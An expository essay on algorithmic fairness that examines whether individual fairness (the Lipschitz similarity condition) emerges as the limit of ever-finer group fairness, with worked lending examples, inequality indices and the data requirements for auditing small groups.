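# Individual fairness as the limit of ever-finer group distinctions

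## Group fairness, individual fairness and the case for finer groups

Group fairness and individual fairness are two kinds of standard for judging algorithms that sort people, such as a model that decides who gets a loan or one that estimates which defendants will commit another crime. Group fairness requires some average, such as an acceptance rate or an error rate, to be equal across named groups or accurate for each of them. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) divides most of the technical work on fair classification into these two kinds.

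Group fairness and individual fairness both rest on the old maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, much of the literature grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The maxim doesn't settle whether like cases are defendants with the same score or defendants who go on to do the same thing.

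### Acceptance rates, error rates and scores

The best-known group criteria concern how often people receive a positive decision, how often the decision is wrong, and what a score means.

Statistical parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. If a lender approves 30 of 100 black applicants, it must approve 60 of 200 white applicants.

Equal false positive rates concern mistakes of one type. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who will not repay. If 50 black applicants would default and the lender approves 10 of them, the false positive rate is 20%, and the lender must also approve 20% of the white applicants who would default. (With COMPAS the "positive" decision is a high-risk label, so a false positive there is a person who gets the label and does not reoffend.)

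A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, a share v of the people who receive a score of v have the outcome. If 100 black applicants and 40 white applicants receive a repayment score of 0.7, then 70 of the black applicants and 28 of the white applicants should repay.

These criteria conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, and 50 people in the first group would repay a loan but only 20 in the second. A lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups, so its error rates are equal. In the first group, it approves 40 people who would repay and 10 who would not, so 80% of its approved borrowers repay. In the second, it approves 16 of each, so only half repay. Chouldechova and Roth cite proofs that, outside trivial settings, no classifier can equalise both types of error rate and the share of approved borrowers who repay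 across groups.

Whichever criterion a lender picks, the guarantee protects only what Chouldechova and Roth call the "average" member of a group. The lender can still treat some members badly if it treats others well enough to offset it.

### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that needs only two attributes. The 400 applicants are 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. A classifier (a rule that sorts people into yes and no) accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. Its acceptance rates are as follows.

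| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares selection rates by race alone or by gender alone finds no gap, even though no black women or white men are selected.

Error rates can hide the same pattern. Suppose half the people in each of the four cells are qualified. The classifier accepts all 50 unqualified black men and none of the 50 unqualified black women, so the false positive rate among black applicants as a whole is 50%. It is also 50% among white applicants, among men and among women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries for political advantage. In their experiments on real datasets, standard machine learning methods produced similar violations without anyone intending them.

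An auditor can see the problem in this example by computing an acceptance rate for each of the four combinations of race and gender. The rates are 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%. Splitting existing groups into smaller ones in this way is called refinement.

Checks of one attribute at a time are still in use. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 large language models to screen pairs of fictitious job applicants who differed only in whether their name was distinctively black or white. The one model from 2023 favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of black-sounding names, and the results for gender moved in a similar direction. Gao and colleagues built profiles for all four combinations of race and gender, but they report only a race gap averaged over gender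 and a gender gap averaged over race. A model that advanced only black men and white women would show a gap of zero on both. There is no sign that any of the models did this, but the two gaps alone cannot rule it out.

Crossing attributes such as race and gender does not always reveal additional disparities. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which six language models played job-seekers from four racial groups and two genders and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the advertisements used "coded-exclusion" rather than inclusive language, the black personas gave the lowest ratings, and these barely differed by gender, averaging 6.80 for black women and 6.78 for black men. A statistical test found no evidence that race and gender interacted (p = 0.62 for inclusive advertisements, 0.21 for the others),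 although with 120 ratings per condition it could have missed a small interaction. A comparison by race alone would still have found the main pattern, but an auditor could know that only after checking the crossed groups.

### From groups to pairs of people

Finer groups reveal the mistreatment in the table above because it followed race and gender exactly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011; usually cited by its 2012 publication date) had already described cases in which statistical parity holds and individuals still suffer blatant unfairness.

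In one example, the strongest students in a minority community go into science and engineering and the weaker ones into finance, while in the rest of the population the pattern is reversed. An employer looking for talent doesn't know this and recruits finance students from both groups at equal rates. Because it ignores group membership, it gets the strongest students from the majority and the weaker ones from the minority.

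A firm can also discriminate deliberately while selecting from two groups at equal rates. Suppose it interviews 10 of 100 minority applicants and 10 of 100 others, but picks the weakest of the minority and the strongest of the others. When the minority candidates do badly, the firm can use their record to justify turning their group away in future. Dwork and colleagues call this the self-fulfilling prophecy, and note that a careless firm can produce a mild version of it by choosing minority candidates at random. Similarly, an advertiser can show a product to equal shares of two groups, but choose people likely to want it in one group and people very unlikely to want it in the other.

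Splitting applicants by both race and gender would not expose the firm with the rigged interviews, because its victims are the well-qualified minority applicants of both genders, and qualification is not a demographic attribute. An auditor could also split the groups by qualification, but would first have to decide which applicants are equally qualified.

Dwork and colleagues put that judgement at the centre of their definition. They suppose a similarity metric d, which gives a number d(x, y) for each pair of people x and y, with 0 meaning that the two are alike for the task at hand. The task matters, since two people may be much alike as borrowers and very different as surgeons. They then let decisions be random. A procedure M assigns to each person x a probability distribution Mx over the possible outcomes, and the system draws the person's outcome from that distribution. Finally, D measures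 how far apart two distributions are. The procedure is fair if, for every pair of people,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

For a yes-or-no decision, with the simplest choice of D, the left-hand side is the difference between two people's chances of a yes. If d(x, y) = 0.1 and x has a 70% chance of a loan, y's chance must be between 60% and 80%. The chances must be equal if d(x, y) = 0 and can differ by any amount if d(x, y) = 1. Mathematicians call this kind of bound on how fast an output can change with its input a Lipschitz condition.

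Randomness keeps the condition from being too rigid. If every decision is a certain yes or no, the difference in treatment between two people is either 0 or 1, so any two people at a distance below 1 must get the same decision. In a chain of people, each at a distance below 1 from the next, everyone would then have to get the same decision. With probabilities, treatment can change gradually along the chain.

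Unlike parity, the condition rules out the rigged interviews. If a strong minority applicant and a strong majority applicant are at distance 0.05, their chances of an interview can differ by at most five percentage points, so the firm cannot reliably invite one and pass over the other.

Dwork and colleagues mainly had online advertising in mind. A 2010 report in *The Wall Street Journal* described a tracking network that sorted visitors to a website into 66 categories, which the bank Capital One used to decide which credit card to show them. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit. Under the Lipschitz condition, the network would have to give similar visitors similar odds of landing in each category. The bank could still pursue its own ends within that limit. It would specify its loss from each outcome for each visitor, and a linear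 program, a standard optimisation method, would find the fair procedure with the lowest expected loss. This approach requires the similarity metric d, which is hard to specify.

### What the condition permits

A lender that refuses everyone or accepts everyone satisfies the Lipschitz condition, because for any two people the difference between their outcomes is zero. Dwork and colleagues mention this to prove that a fair procedure always exists. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) count it as a defect of the condition. They point out that a court that releases every defendant before trial passes the test, even though only some will return for their hearings and commit no crime in the meantime.

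Speicher and colleagues also consider reversing all the decisions of a classifier that satisfies the condition. Two people whose chances of a yes were 70% and 65% now have chances of 30% and 35%, so the gap is still five points. In general |(1 − p) − (1 − q)| = |p − q|, so the reversed classifier satisfies the condition whenever the original does. The researchers observe that the definition would count a court as fair even if it released exactly those defendants who will go on to violate the terms of their release.

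How damaging this is depends on what the definition is meant to do. Dwork and colleagues use the metric to measure how similar people are, not to settle who should get what. They intend the same metric to serve different aims, since one advertiser may want to reach people with poor credit and another people with good credit. Merit enters through the loss function that the optimisation minimises. A lender that wants its money back has no reason to lend only to defaulters, but only its own interest stops it. Under the Lipschitz condition, a person who deserves a loan and does not get one has a complaint only if someone similar had a better chance.

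The condition also does not guarantee statistical parity. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which a minority makes up a tenth, say 100 people in 1,000, and a metric that tracks credit scores. The metric puts people into two clusters, with almost no distance inside a cluster and a distance close to 1 between them. The low-credit cluster holds 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority, and the high-credit cluster holds the remaining 10 and 810. A lender that shows its better offer only to the high-credit cluster treats similar people similarly, but it shows that offer to 90% of the majority and only 10% of the minority.

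That gap of 80 points is the largest that this metric allows. Dwork and colleagues proved that when distances never exceed 1, the largest difference in acceptance rates that the Lipschitz condition permits between two groups equals their Earthmover distance. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to match the other group's distribution. Here 80% of the minority would have to move from the low cluster to the high one, a distance of about 1. So the condition implies approximate parity only between groups that are already close together under the metric. When groups are far apart, as they are here, a hostile lender could stay within the condition while replacing the low-credit offer with a message meant to drive people away, and so lose nine-tenths of the minority while keeping nine-tenths of the majority.

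The two notions may be closer than these examples suggest. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, a later reply to the 2012 definition, links that definition closely to base rate tracking, a group criterion that requires differences between groups in average score to match differences in how often the outcome occurs. The reply also argues that group criteria are at least as powerful as individual ones for diagnosing algorithmic bias.

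If that is right, finer groups seem like the natural next step. Crossing race with gender revealed a wrong that neither attribute showed alone. An auditor could add age and disability, then income, schooling and work history, which would begin to separate the strong applicants from the weak ones in the rigged interviews. Each step leaves fewer people in each group, and the process can only stop when every group has a single member. At that point, does a requirement on group averages become a requirement that similar people be treated similarly?

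## What happens when groups are split down to single people

When groups are split down to single people, the result depends on which fairness requirement the auditor applies. Equal acceptance rates, equal error rates, accurate scores and equal benefits each become a different rule for individuals, and none of these rules uses a similarity metric.

### Equal acceptance rates

Let f(x) be person x's chance of a yes from a predictor f. Statistical parity requires the average of f over each group to equal its average m over the whole population. If each person is a group of one, the group's average is f(x), so f(x) must equal m for everyone. A lender that wants to accept half of its applicants must then give each of them a 50% chance, however likely they are to repay.

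Parity between single people requires the lender to give everyone the same chance of acceptance, so it can accept everyone, refuse everyone or run a lottery with equal odds. The Lipschitz condition requires the same thing when d(x, y) = 0 for every pair. Parity on single people is therefore a form of individual fairness, but one whose metric counts any two people as alike.

Kearns and colleagues avoid this endpoint by weighting each group's violation by the group's size. For a group g, they multiply α, g's share of the population, by β, the gap between g's acceptance rate and the overall rate. The classifier passes if this product is at most some tolerance γ for every group.

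With γ set at 0.01, the gerrymandered classifier from the 400-applicant example passes when the auditor checks race alone, fails when she checks the four combinations of race and gender, and passes again when she checks only individuals. Black applicants as a whole have no gap, so their product is 0. Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so their product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, far above the tolerance. A single black woman has the same 50-point gap but is only 1/400 of the population, so her product is 0.00125, which is below the tolerance.

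Since β can never exceed 1, a group that makes up less than a share γ of the population cannot fail the test. Kearns and colleagues accept this because nobody can reliably estimate a very small group's acceptance rate from a sample. Their auditor also keeps the large groups when she adds small ones, so the gap for black women still counts. It would stop counting only if she removed the larger groups and kept the single people.

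### Equal error rates

A single loan applicant has no false positive rate in the ordinary sense, because a rate is calculated over several people. Kearns and colleagues solve this by letting the classifier decide at random. The false positive rate of one person who would default is then that person's chance of getting the loan.

Equal false positive rates across single people require that everyone who would default have the same chance, p₀, of getting a loan. Equal false negative rates likewise require that everyone who would repay have the same chance, p₁. If p₀ must also be smaller than p₁, the result is what Kearns and colleagues call the "weakly meritocratic" fairness of Joseph and colleagues, who proposed in 2016 that a less qualified applicant should never have a better chance than a more qualified one.

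This standard is much stricter than equal error rates for large groups. Suppose 50 people in a group would repay, and a lender approves 40 of them. The lender meets the standard if each of the 50 had an 80% chance of approval. If 40 were certain to be approved and the other 10 were certain to be refused, the group's approval rate is still 80%, but the lender fails the standard because people who would all repay had different chances.

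The standard amounts to a Lipschitz condition plus a rule about which side must do better, which excludes the reversed classifiers that Speicher and colleagues complained about. Two people are at distance 0 if they have the same outcome and at distance 1 if they do not. The outcomes supply this metric, so nobody has to choose one, but it is crude. A borrower who misses the last payment is at distance 0 from one who never pays anything, and at distance 1 from one who pays the last instalment a day before the deadline.

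A lender also has to tell repayers from defaulters before it lends. Suppose two applicants have identical files, but one will repay and the other will not. The lender cannot distinguish them, so it gives them the same chance of a loan. Since every defaulter must have the chance p₀ and every repayer the chance p₁, this one pair forces p₀ = p₁. That breaks the rule that p₀ be smaller and gives every applicant the same chance, as in the lottery.

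Joseph and colleagues avoid this problem by defining merit differently. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), which extends their work, deals with algorithms that repeatedly choose among candidates and learn from the results. Merit there is the result expected from a candidate with given features, so two people with identical files have equal merit. An algorithm may favour one candidate only once the data establish that this candidate's expected result is higher, and it needs no information about anybody's group. This approach requires an assumption about how merit depends on features, for example that it is a weighted sum of them. Kearns and colleagues point out that, unlike equal rates for a few large groups, a guarantee for single people needs some assumption of this kind.

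### Accurate scores

Suppose the auditor wants scores to be accurate. Let p*(x) be the probability of the outcome for person x, given all the information available to the algorithm. A predictor f is accurate on a group if its average score there equals the group's average p*. For a group containing only person x, this means f(x) = p*(x).

Calibration gives the same result. If the group is one person with a score of v, the expected share with the outcome is p*(x), so v must equal p*(x). If an auditor insisted on using the actual outcome instead, the share would be either 0 or 1, and only a perfect prediction would satisfy her.

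Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes a similar view of individual fairness, in which a model that scores job applications is fair to an applicant if its score matches the applicant's true chance of success. That chance is unknown, and whether we can ever learn it from data is a separate problem.

Accuracy and parity conflict as groups shrink. In a group of two applicants whose chances of repaying are 0.9 and 0.1, a score of 0.5 for both is accurate on average and treats them equally. Once the auditor puts them in separate groups, accuracy requires scores of 0.9 and 0.1, while parity still requires one score for both. When every group is a single person, both requirements can be met only if everyone has the same chance of repaying.

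Setting f = p* satisfies the Lipschitz condition with equality for the metric d(x, y) = |p*(x) − p*(y)|, but it can violate the condition for other metrics. Suppose two students have chances of 0.7 and 0.6 of finishing a degree, and the whole difference arises because one of them must work nights to pay the rent. A college might decide that they are alike as applicants and set their distance at 0. Scores of 0.7 and 0.6 would then be accurate for each student but violate individual fairness. Splitting the students into finer groups cannot settle whether the night work should count.

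### Equal benefits

Speicher and colleagues borrow the indices economists use to measure income inequality, but replace income with the benefit each person gets from a decision. A loan applicant has a benefit of 2 if the classifier accepts them but they would default, 1 if it judges them correctly, and 0 if it refuses them but they would repay. The formula is b = ŷ − y + 1, where ŷ is the decision (1 for accept, 0 for refuse) and y is the outcome (1 for repay, 0 for default).

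Their index is called generalised entropy. With exponent 2, for n people whose mean benefit is μ, it is

E = (1/2n) Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1].

The index is 0 when everyone has the same benefit, and it rises as benefits become more unequal. It splits exactly into two parts for any division of the population into separate groups. The between-group part is the value the index would have if everyone received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

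Speicher and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier C₁ that judges ten people in three groups, here labelled P, Q and R.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | P | P | Q | Q | Q | Q | R | R | R | R |
| Would repay | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| C₁ accepts | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
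| Benefit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C₁ accepts half of each group, so it satisfies statistical parity. The benefits add up to 10, which makes the mean 1 and reduces each term of the index to b² − 1. The squares of the benefits add up to 14, so total inequality is (14 − 10)/20 = 0.2.

The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if each person had their group's average: 1 in P, 1.25 in Q and 0.75 in R. The squares of these values are 1 for the two people in P, 1.5625 for the four in Q and 0.5625 for the four in R, which add up to 10.5. The between-group part is therefore (10.5 − 10)/20 = 0.025. An auditor who compares only the three groups sees an eighth of the total inequality, because the other 0.175 is within the groups.

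Splitting each group of four into consecutive pairs gives averages of 0.5 for persons 3 and 4, 2 for persons 5 and 6, 1 for persons 7 and 8, and 0.5 for persons 9 and 10. The squares add up to 13, and the between-group part rises to (13 − 10)/20 = 0.15. With ten groups of one person, each average is that person's own benefit, so the squares add up to 14 again and the between-group part is 0.2, which is all of the inequality.

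How much a split reveals depends on where the auditor makes it. If she pairs person 3 with person 5 and person 4 with person 6, the averages in Q are 1.5 and 1, and the between-group part is only 0.05. Speicher and colleagues prove that splitting groups further can never lower the between-group part. The old group's average is the weighted average of the new groups' averages, so a split can only move inequality from the within-group part to the between-group part, and it does so whenever the new averages differ.

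When each group is a single person, the index is 0 only if everyone has the same benefit. A person who would repay can have a benefit of 0 or 1, and a person who would default can have 1 or 2. So if the population contains both, everyone's benefit must be 1, and the classifier must make no mistakes. The requirement is different if benefit is defined as 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, which Speicher and colleagues also consider. Perfect equality then requires the same decision for everyone.

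Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, argue from this arithmetic that individual fairness can naturally be seen as an extreme case of group fairness. When each group contains one person, there is no inequality within groups, so the between-group part is the whole index. They find the same pattern in another proposal, average individual fairness, which covers many classification tasks and requires everyone to have the same overall error rate across them. Because each person is classified many times, a single person has an error rate just as a group does.

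For these measures, Jin and colleagues are right. But the individual fairness reached by splitting groups down to single people is equality among everybody, whether or not they are similar. The index depends on which benefits occur, not on who receives them, so inequality would still be 0.2 if persons 4 and 5 swapped benefits. Under the Lipschitz condition, who receives what can matter a great deal, and Speicher and colleagues note that the 2012 definition lacks this kind of anonymity.

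The decomposition also gives a reason to look beyond the first few groups. Suppose a lender judges two groups of four. It wrongly refuses one person in the first group, so the benefits there are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and it makes no mistakes in the second. The between-group part is about 0.010 and the total about 0.071. The lender cannot tell whom it refused wrongly, so it closes the gap between the group averages by accepting a different member of the first group, who then defaults. The benefits in that group are now 1, 1, 2 and 0. Both groups average 1, so the between-group part falls to 0, but the total rises to 0.125.

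Speicher and colleagues prove a general result comparing a classifier that minimizes total inequality with one that minimizes only between-group inequality, when both must meet the same accuracy requirement. If the two differ in between-group inequality, the second has more inequality within groups and in total. In experiments on an income dataset of 44,434 people and the COMPAS data on 5,786 defendants, existing methods for fair learning removed between-group inequality. However, this could be a small fraction of the total, and the total could end up higher than under ordinary training.

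### How much group averages hide in practice

*Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) compares inequality between groups with inequality between individuals in recommender systems, which suggest films, jobs or music to their users. The study used three datasets and four open language models of similar size, all released in the second half of 2024. Each model recommended further items based on a user's history, once with the user's personal attributes in the prompt and once without, which makes eight runs.

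The researchers scored each list of ten recommendations with NDCG, a standard measure of quality. It is 0 if the list contains none of the user's held-out choices, and rises towards 1 as more of those choices appear near the top. They then grouped users by crossing three attributes, such as gender, age and occupation for the film dataset, and computed the Gini index, first for the group averages and then for the individual users. The Gini index is another measure of inequality, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

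These are the results for the model GLM-4-9B without personal attributes in the prompt. The last column gives the share of users who received at least one successful recommendation.

| Dataset | Test users | Groups | Gini, groups | Gini, individuals | Users with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 620 | 12 | 0.130 | 0.705 | 37.7% |
| Music | 16,611 | 29 | 0.162 | 0.462 | 65.8% |
| Jobs | 523 | 36 | 0.828 | 0.956 | 5.4% |

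For this model, inequality grew as the researchers formed groups from one, two and then three attributes, and it was always highest among individuals. Inequality inside groups stayed almost as high as inequality among all individuals, even with the finest grouping.

Rampisela and colleagues also tested whether a group measure could stand in for an individual one. They ranked the eight runs from most to least fair under ten group measures and three individual measures, and no group measure consistently gave the same ranking as any individual measure. The same run was always fairest for both groups and individuals under the Gini index and under the Atkinson index, another measure from the study of incomes, but not under the standard deviation. For films, the run with the smallest standard deviation across individuals was one by Llama-3.1-8B, which also had the worst recommendations of the eight.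 *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), which includes the study, concludes that developers need to evaluate both kinds of fairness.

Much of the gap in the table comes from how the study scores a user. In the film dataset, 62.3% of users had no successful recommendation and scored 0. When a share z of a population has nothing, the Gini index is at least z, so the index for films had to be at least 0.623. For jobs the minimum was 0.946, and the measured value was 0.956. If every film user had the same 37.7% chance of a success and only luck decided who got one, the individual index would still be above 0.6. Averages over groups of 31 users, the median group size in that dataset, would be much closer together because the luck would largely cancel out.

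Luck may therefore account for a large part of the differences between users that the group averages hid. The study's individual standard is equal quality for every user. It uses no similarity metric, so its figures cannot show whether the recommenders treated similar users differently.

### Parity with allowances

Parity on single people gives everyone the same chance of a yes, so the average chance in any larger group is the same too. It therefore implies parity on every possible group. The Lipschitz condition with a useful metric does not imply this, so similarity-based fairness is not the limit of ever-finer parity.

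It does not, as the lender with two credit clusters showed. The Earthmover distance limits the gap between two groups, and most of Dwork and colleagues' proof needs only a simple argument about pairs.

Take two groups of equal size and match each member of one with a member of the other. Under the Lipschitz condition, the chances of two matched people differ by at most the distance between them. The average chances of the two groups therefore differ by at most the average distance over the matched pairs. This is true for every way of matching them, so the matching with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit. That smallest average is the Earthmover distance. (When the groups differ in size, the argument still works if one person can be shared among several partners.)

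For example, place people on a credit scale from 0 to 1 and measure the distance between two people as the difference between their positions. One group has members at 0.1 and 0.4, and the other at 0.3 and 0.8. Matching 0.1 with 0.3 and 0.4 with 0.8 gives distances of 0.2 and 0.4, an average of 0.3. The other possible matching gives 0.7 and 0.1, an average of 0.4. The Earthmover distance is the smaller average, 0.3, so no procedure that satisfies the condition can favour one group by more than 30 percentage points on average. A procedure that gives each person a chance equal to their position reaches this limit, since the group averages are 25% and 55%. The rest of the proof uses the theory of linear programs to show that some procedure always reaches the limit.

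When the groups in the theorem shrink to one person each, only one matching is possible, so the Earthmover distance between them is just d(x, y). The limit on the gap between them is then the Lipschitz condition itself. Individual fairness in the 2012 sense is thus parity between single people with an allowance for each pair, and the similarity metric is the list of allowances. Ordinary parity sets every allowance at zero, which makes it the strictest case. An auditor cannot learn what any nonzero allowance should be by splitting groups further.

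Adding parity to the Lipschitz condition can again force a lottery, in which everyone has the same chance, even when the groups are large. In the example with two credit clusters, suppose everyone in the low cluster has a chance l of seeing the better offer and everyone in the high cluster has a chance h. The low cluster holds 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority. The minority's average chance is then 0.9l + 0.1h, and the majority's is 0.1l + 0.9h. Parity requires these to be equal, which happens only if l = h. Dwork and colleagues observe of a similar case that such solutions are fair but leave no room for the lender's own aims.

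Dwork and colleagues' solution is to keep parity between the minority and the majority, keep the Lipschitz condition within each group, and relax it for pairs from different groups. The procedure matches minority members to majority members so that the average distance between them is as small as possible, then gives the minority members the same chances as their matches. Minority applicants in the low cluster may then do better than majority applicants in the same cluster. Dwork and colleagues present this as a fair form of affirmative action. It still needs the metric, both within each group and for the matching.

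### Treating members of a group alike

Parity compares one group with another. An auditor might instead require a decision-maker to treat all members of a group alike, as a bank would if it showed the same credit card to every visitor in one of the 66 marketing categories. Jin and colleagues point out that many definitions of group fairness tacitly assume equal treatment within groups.

Splitting people into smaller groups weakens the requirement that everyone in a group have the same chance. If 400 applicants form one group, the rule covers 79,800 pairs of people. If they are split into four groups of 100, it covers 19,800 pairs, and with 200 groups of two it covers 200. With 400 groups of one it covers no pairs, so the decision-maker can treat each applicant in any way without breaking the rule.

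The same thing happens when the rule is written as a metric. Two people in the same group are at distance 0, and two people in different groups are at distance 1, which permits any difference in treatment. Each split moves some pairs from distance 0 to distance 1, until every pair is at distance 1. Under parity, every pair ends up at distance 0. A metric useful to a lender or an employer has to lie between these extremes.

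With single-person groups, neither parity between groups nor equal treatment within them would help in the case of the rigged interviews. Parity would make the firm give strong and weak applicants the same chance of an interview. Equal treatment within groups would let the firm continue as before, because each group has only one member. Protecting the strong minority applicants requires comparing them with the strong majority applicants, using a metric of how similar two applicants are.

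Binns holds that a fairness measure for very fine groups is still a group measure, however many attributes the auditor combines. He also argues that individual fairness is itself a kind of generalisation about groups. An algorithm makes the same prediction for everyone with the same features, so an "individual" to the algorithm is everyone who shares the same relevant features. None of them gets the assessment of their own case that a judge with discretion might give.

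Two applicants with identical files remain a group of two for the algorithm, so individual fairness does not look at people one by one. But the Lipschitz condition also limits how differently a decision-maker may treat people at neighbouring points, which requires the distances between those points. An auditor can reach this condition by splitting sets of pairs instead of sets of people, but only because the distance for each pair is already given.

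## Why guarantees for single people cannot be checked from data

A lender makes one loan to an applicant, and she either repays it or defaults. If a model gave her a 70% chance of repaying, neither result shows that 70% was wrong. To test the figure directly, an auditor would have to watch the same applicant take out the same loan many times.

When groups shrink to single people, accuracy requires each score f(x) to equal the benchmark probability p*(x). The auditor never observes p*(x), only a yes or a no. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, a random set of days, fixed before the start of time, has a 100% chance of rain and the rest have 0%. Weather records of any length look the same in both worlds, so they cannot show whether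 a daily forecast of 50% is exactly right every day, as in the first world, or wrong every day, as in the second.

This obstacle affects only those rules for single people that depend on outcomes. An auditor who can run the lender's program could feed it one applicant's file a thousand times and measure that applicant's chance of approval. She could then check for equal acceptance rates, or for the Lipschitz condition if she had the metric. But she can't measure the applicant's chance of repaying the loan this way, because she can observe the outcome only once.

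### How many people a rate needs

The usual remedy is to pool people who share some attributes and measure the rate among them. If the true rate is r and the sample holds n people, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). The margin is widest when r is 0.5. To bring it down to 5 percentage points, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2,

or 385 people. A rate near 10% would need only 139, but the auditor doesn't know the rate in advance.

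If she splits the population by several yes/no attributes at once, each combination is a cell that needs its own 385 people.

| Yes/no attributes | Cells | People needed, if evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1,540 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 394,240 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 403,701,760 |

Twenty attributes is a short list for a credit file, but checking every combination of them already takes more people than live in the United States. People are also spread unevenly across the combinations. If one person in 100,000 has a certain combination, the auditor must sample about 38.5 million people to find 385 who have it. To measure a false positive rate in lending, she can use only people who would default, so if one in ten defaults, she needs a sample ten times as large.

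The 95% confidence also applies to each cell separately, so about 51 of the 1,024 estimates could be off by more than 5 points by chance alone. To be 95% sure that every estimate is within 5 points, the auditor needs about 1,650 people per cell, or 1.7 million in all.

### Why overlapping groups need less data

An auditor can examine many more groups with less data if the groups overlap and she accepts larger errors for smaller groups. With separate cells, each person counts towards only one, whereas a black woman over 40 can count towards the overlapping groups of women, black women and women over 40. Kearns and colleagues note that a sample of order d/ε² is enough to estimate 2^d group averages to within ε, so doubling the number of groups adds only a fixed number of people to the sample.

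The sample can be smaller because the auditor measures each group against the whole population. For a group g, the auditor estimates the share of all applicants who belong to g and repay. Everyone in the sample contributes to this estimate, because people outside g count as 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an estimate from n people is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With K groups, the chance that at least one estimate is that far off is at most K times this bound. To keep this chance fixed, the sample has to grow only with the logarithm of K.

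Suppose the auditor has twenty yes/no attributes and can require, forbid or ignore each one. That defines 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) groups. With ε at 0.05 and 95% confidence for all the groups together, the formula gives a sample size of about 5,100 people.

Small groups, however, get very little protection. To find the repayment rate inside g, the auditor divides her estimate by g's share of the population, α, so the error can reach 0.05/α. That is 10 percentage points for half the population, but 100 for a twentieth, which makes the estimate useless. Kearns and colleagues make the same allowance in their fairness test by multiplying a group's gap by its size.

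Without this allowance, much more data is needed. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, calculate how large a sample must be for the calibration error measured in every group on a list to be within ε of the true one. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in proportion to 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. They prove that the 1/γ is unavoidable. In a population of N people, a single-person group has γ = 1/N, so the sample must be of the order of N/ε². If ε is 0.05, that is 400N, or hundreds of outcomes for every person.

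### Groups that exist only afterwards

If an auditor demands fairness for every conceivable group above a certain size, rather than for single people, even exactly correct scores can fail. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have an 80% chance of repaying, and the lender gives each of them a score of 0.8. About 200 default. Those 200 people are a fifth of the applicants, and the lender fails the test because their average score is 0.8 but their repayment rate is zero.

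Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier does badly on at least one group, the people it misclassifies. They compare demanding fairness for every possible group to overfitting, the mistake of fitting a model to the accidents of one sample. They also criticise an auditing method that Zhang and Neill proposed in 2016 for searching all possible subgroups, because a search that wide will find some large gaps by chance.

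Their remedy is to define the groups by attributes known before the outcome, and to limit how flexible the definitions can be. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of people that the collection of groups can divide in every possible way. The sample needed grows in proportion to it. If the collection contains every conceivable group, its VC dimension is the size of the population. With a restricted collection, an auditor can test a suspicion on new data. If last year renters with two jobs repaid more often than their scores predicted, she can check whether the same thing happens this year. She can't do this for a group such as "people who will default", because she can't tell which of this year's applicants belong to it.

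*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an algorithm predicts the chance of rain in two cities on ten winter days, a year ahead. It gives city A an 80% chance on each day and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two of the days in B, as predicted. The mayor of A complains that the forecasts hurt tourism. She asks why the algorithm gave A's sunny days an 80% chance of rain when it gave B's, which were just as sunny, a 20% chance.

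She is in effect demanding equal error rates. But a year ahead, nothing distinguished A's sunny days from its rainy ones, while the difference between the cities was clear. The algorithm could have satisfied her by predicting 50% everywhere, but its predictions would then have been off by 30 points on average in both cities. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that when outcomes are partly unpredictable, unequal error rates do not necessarily indicate discrimination.

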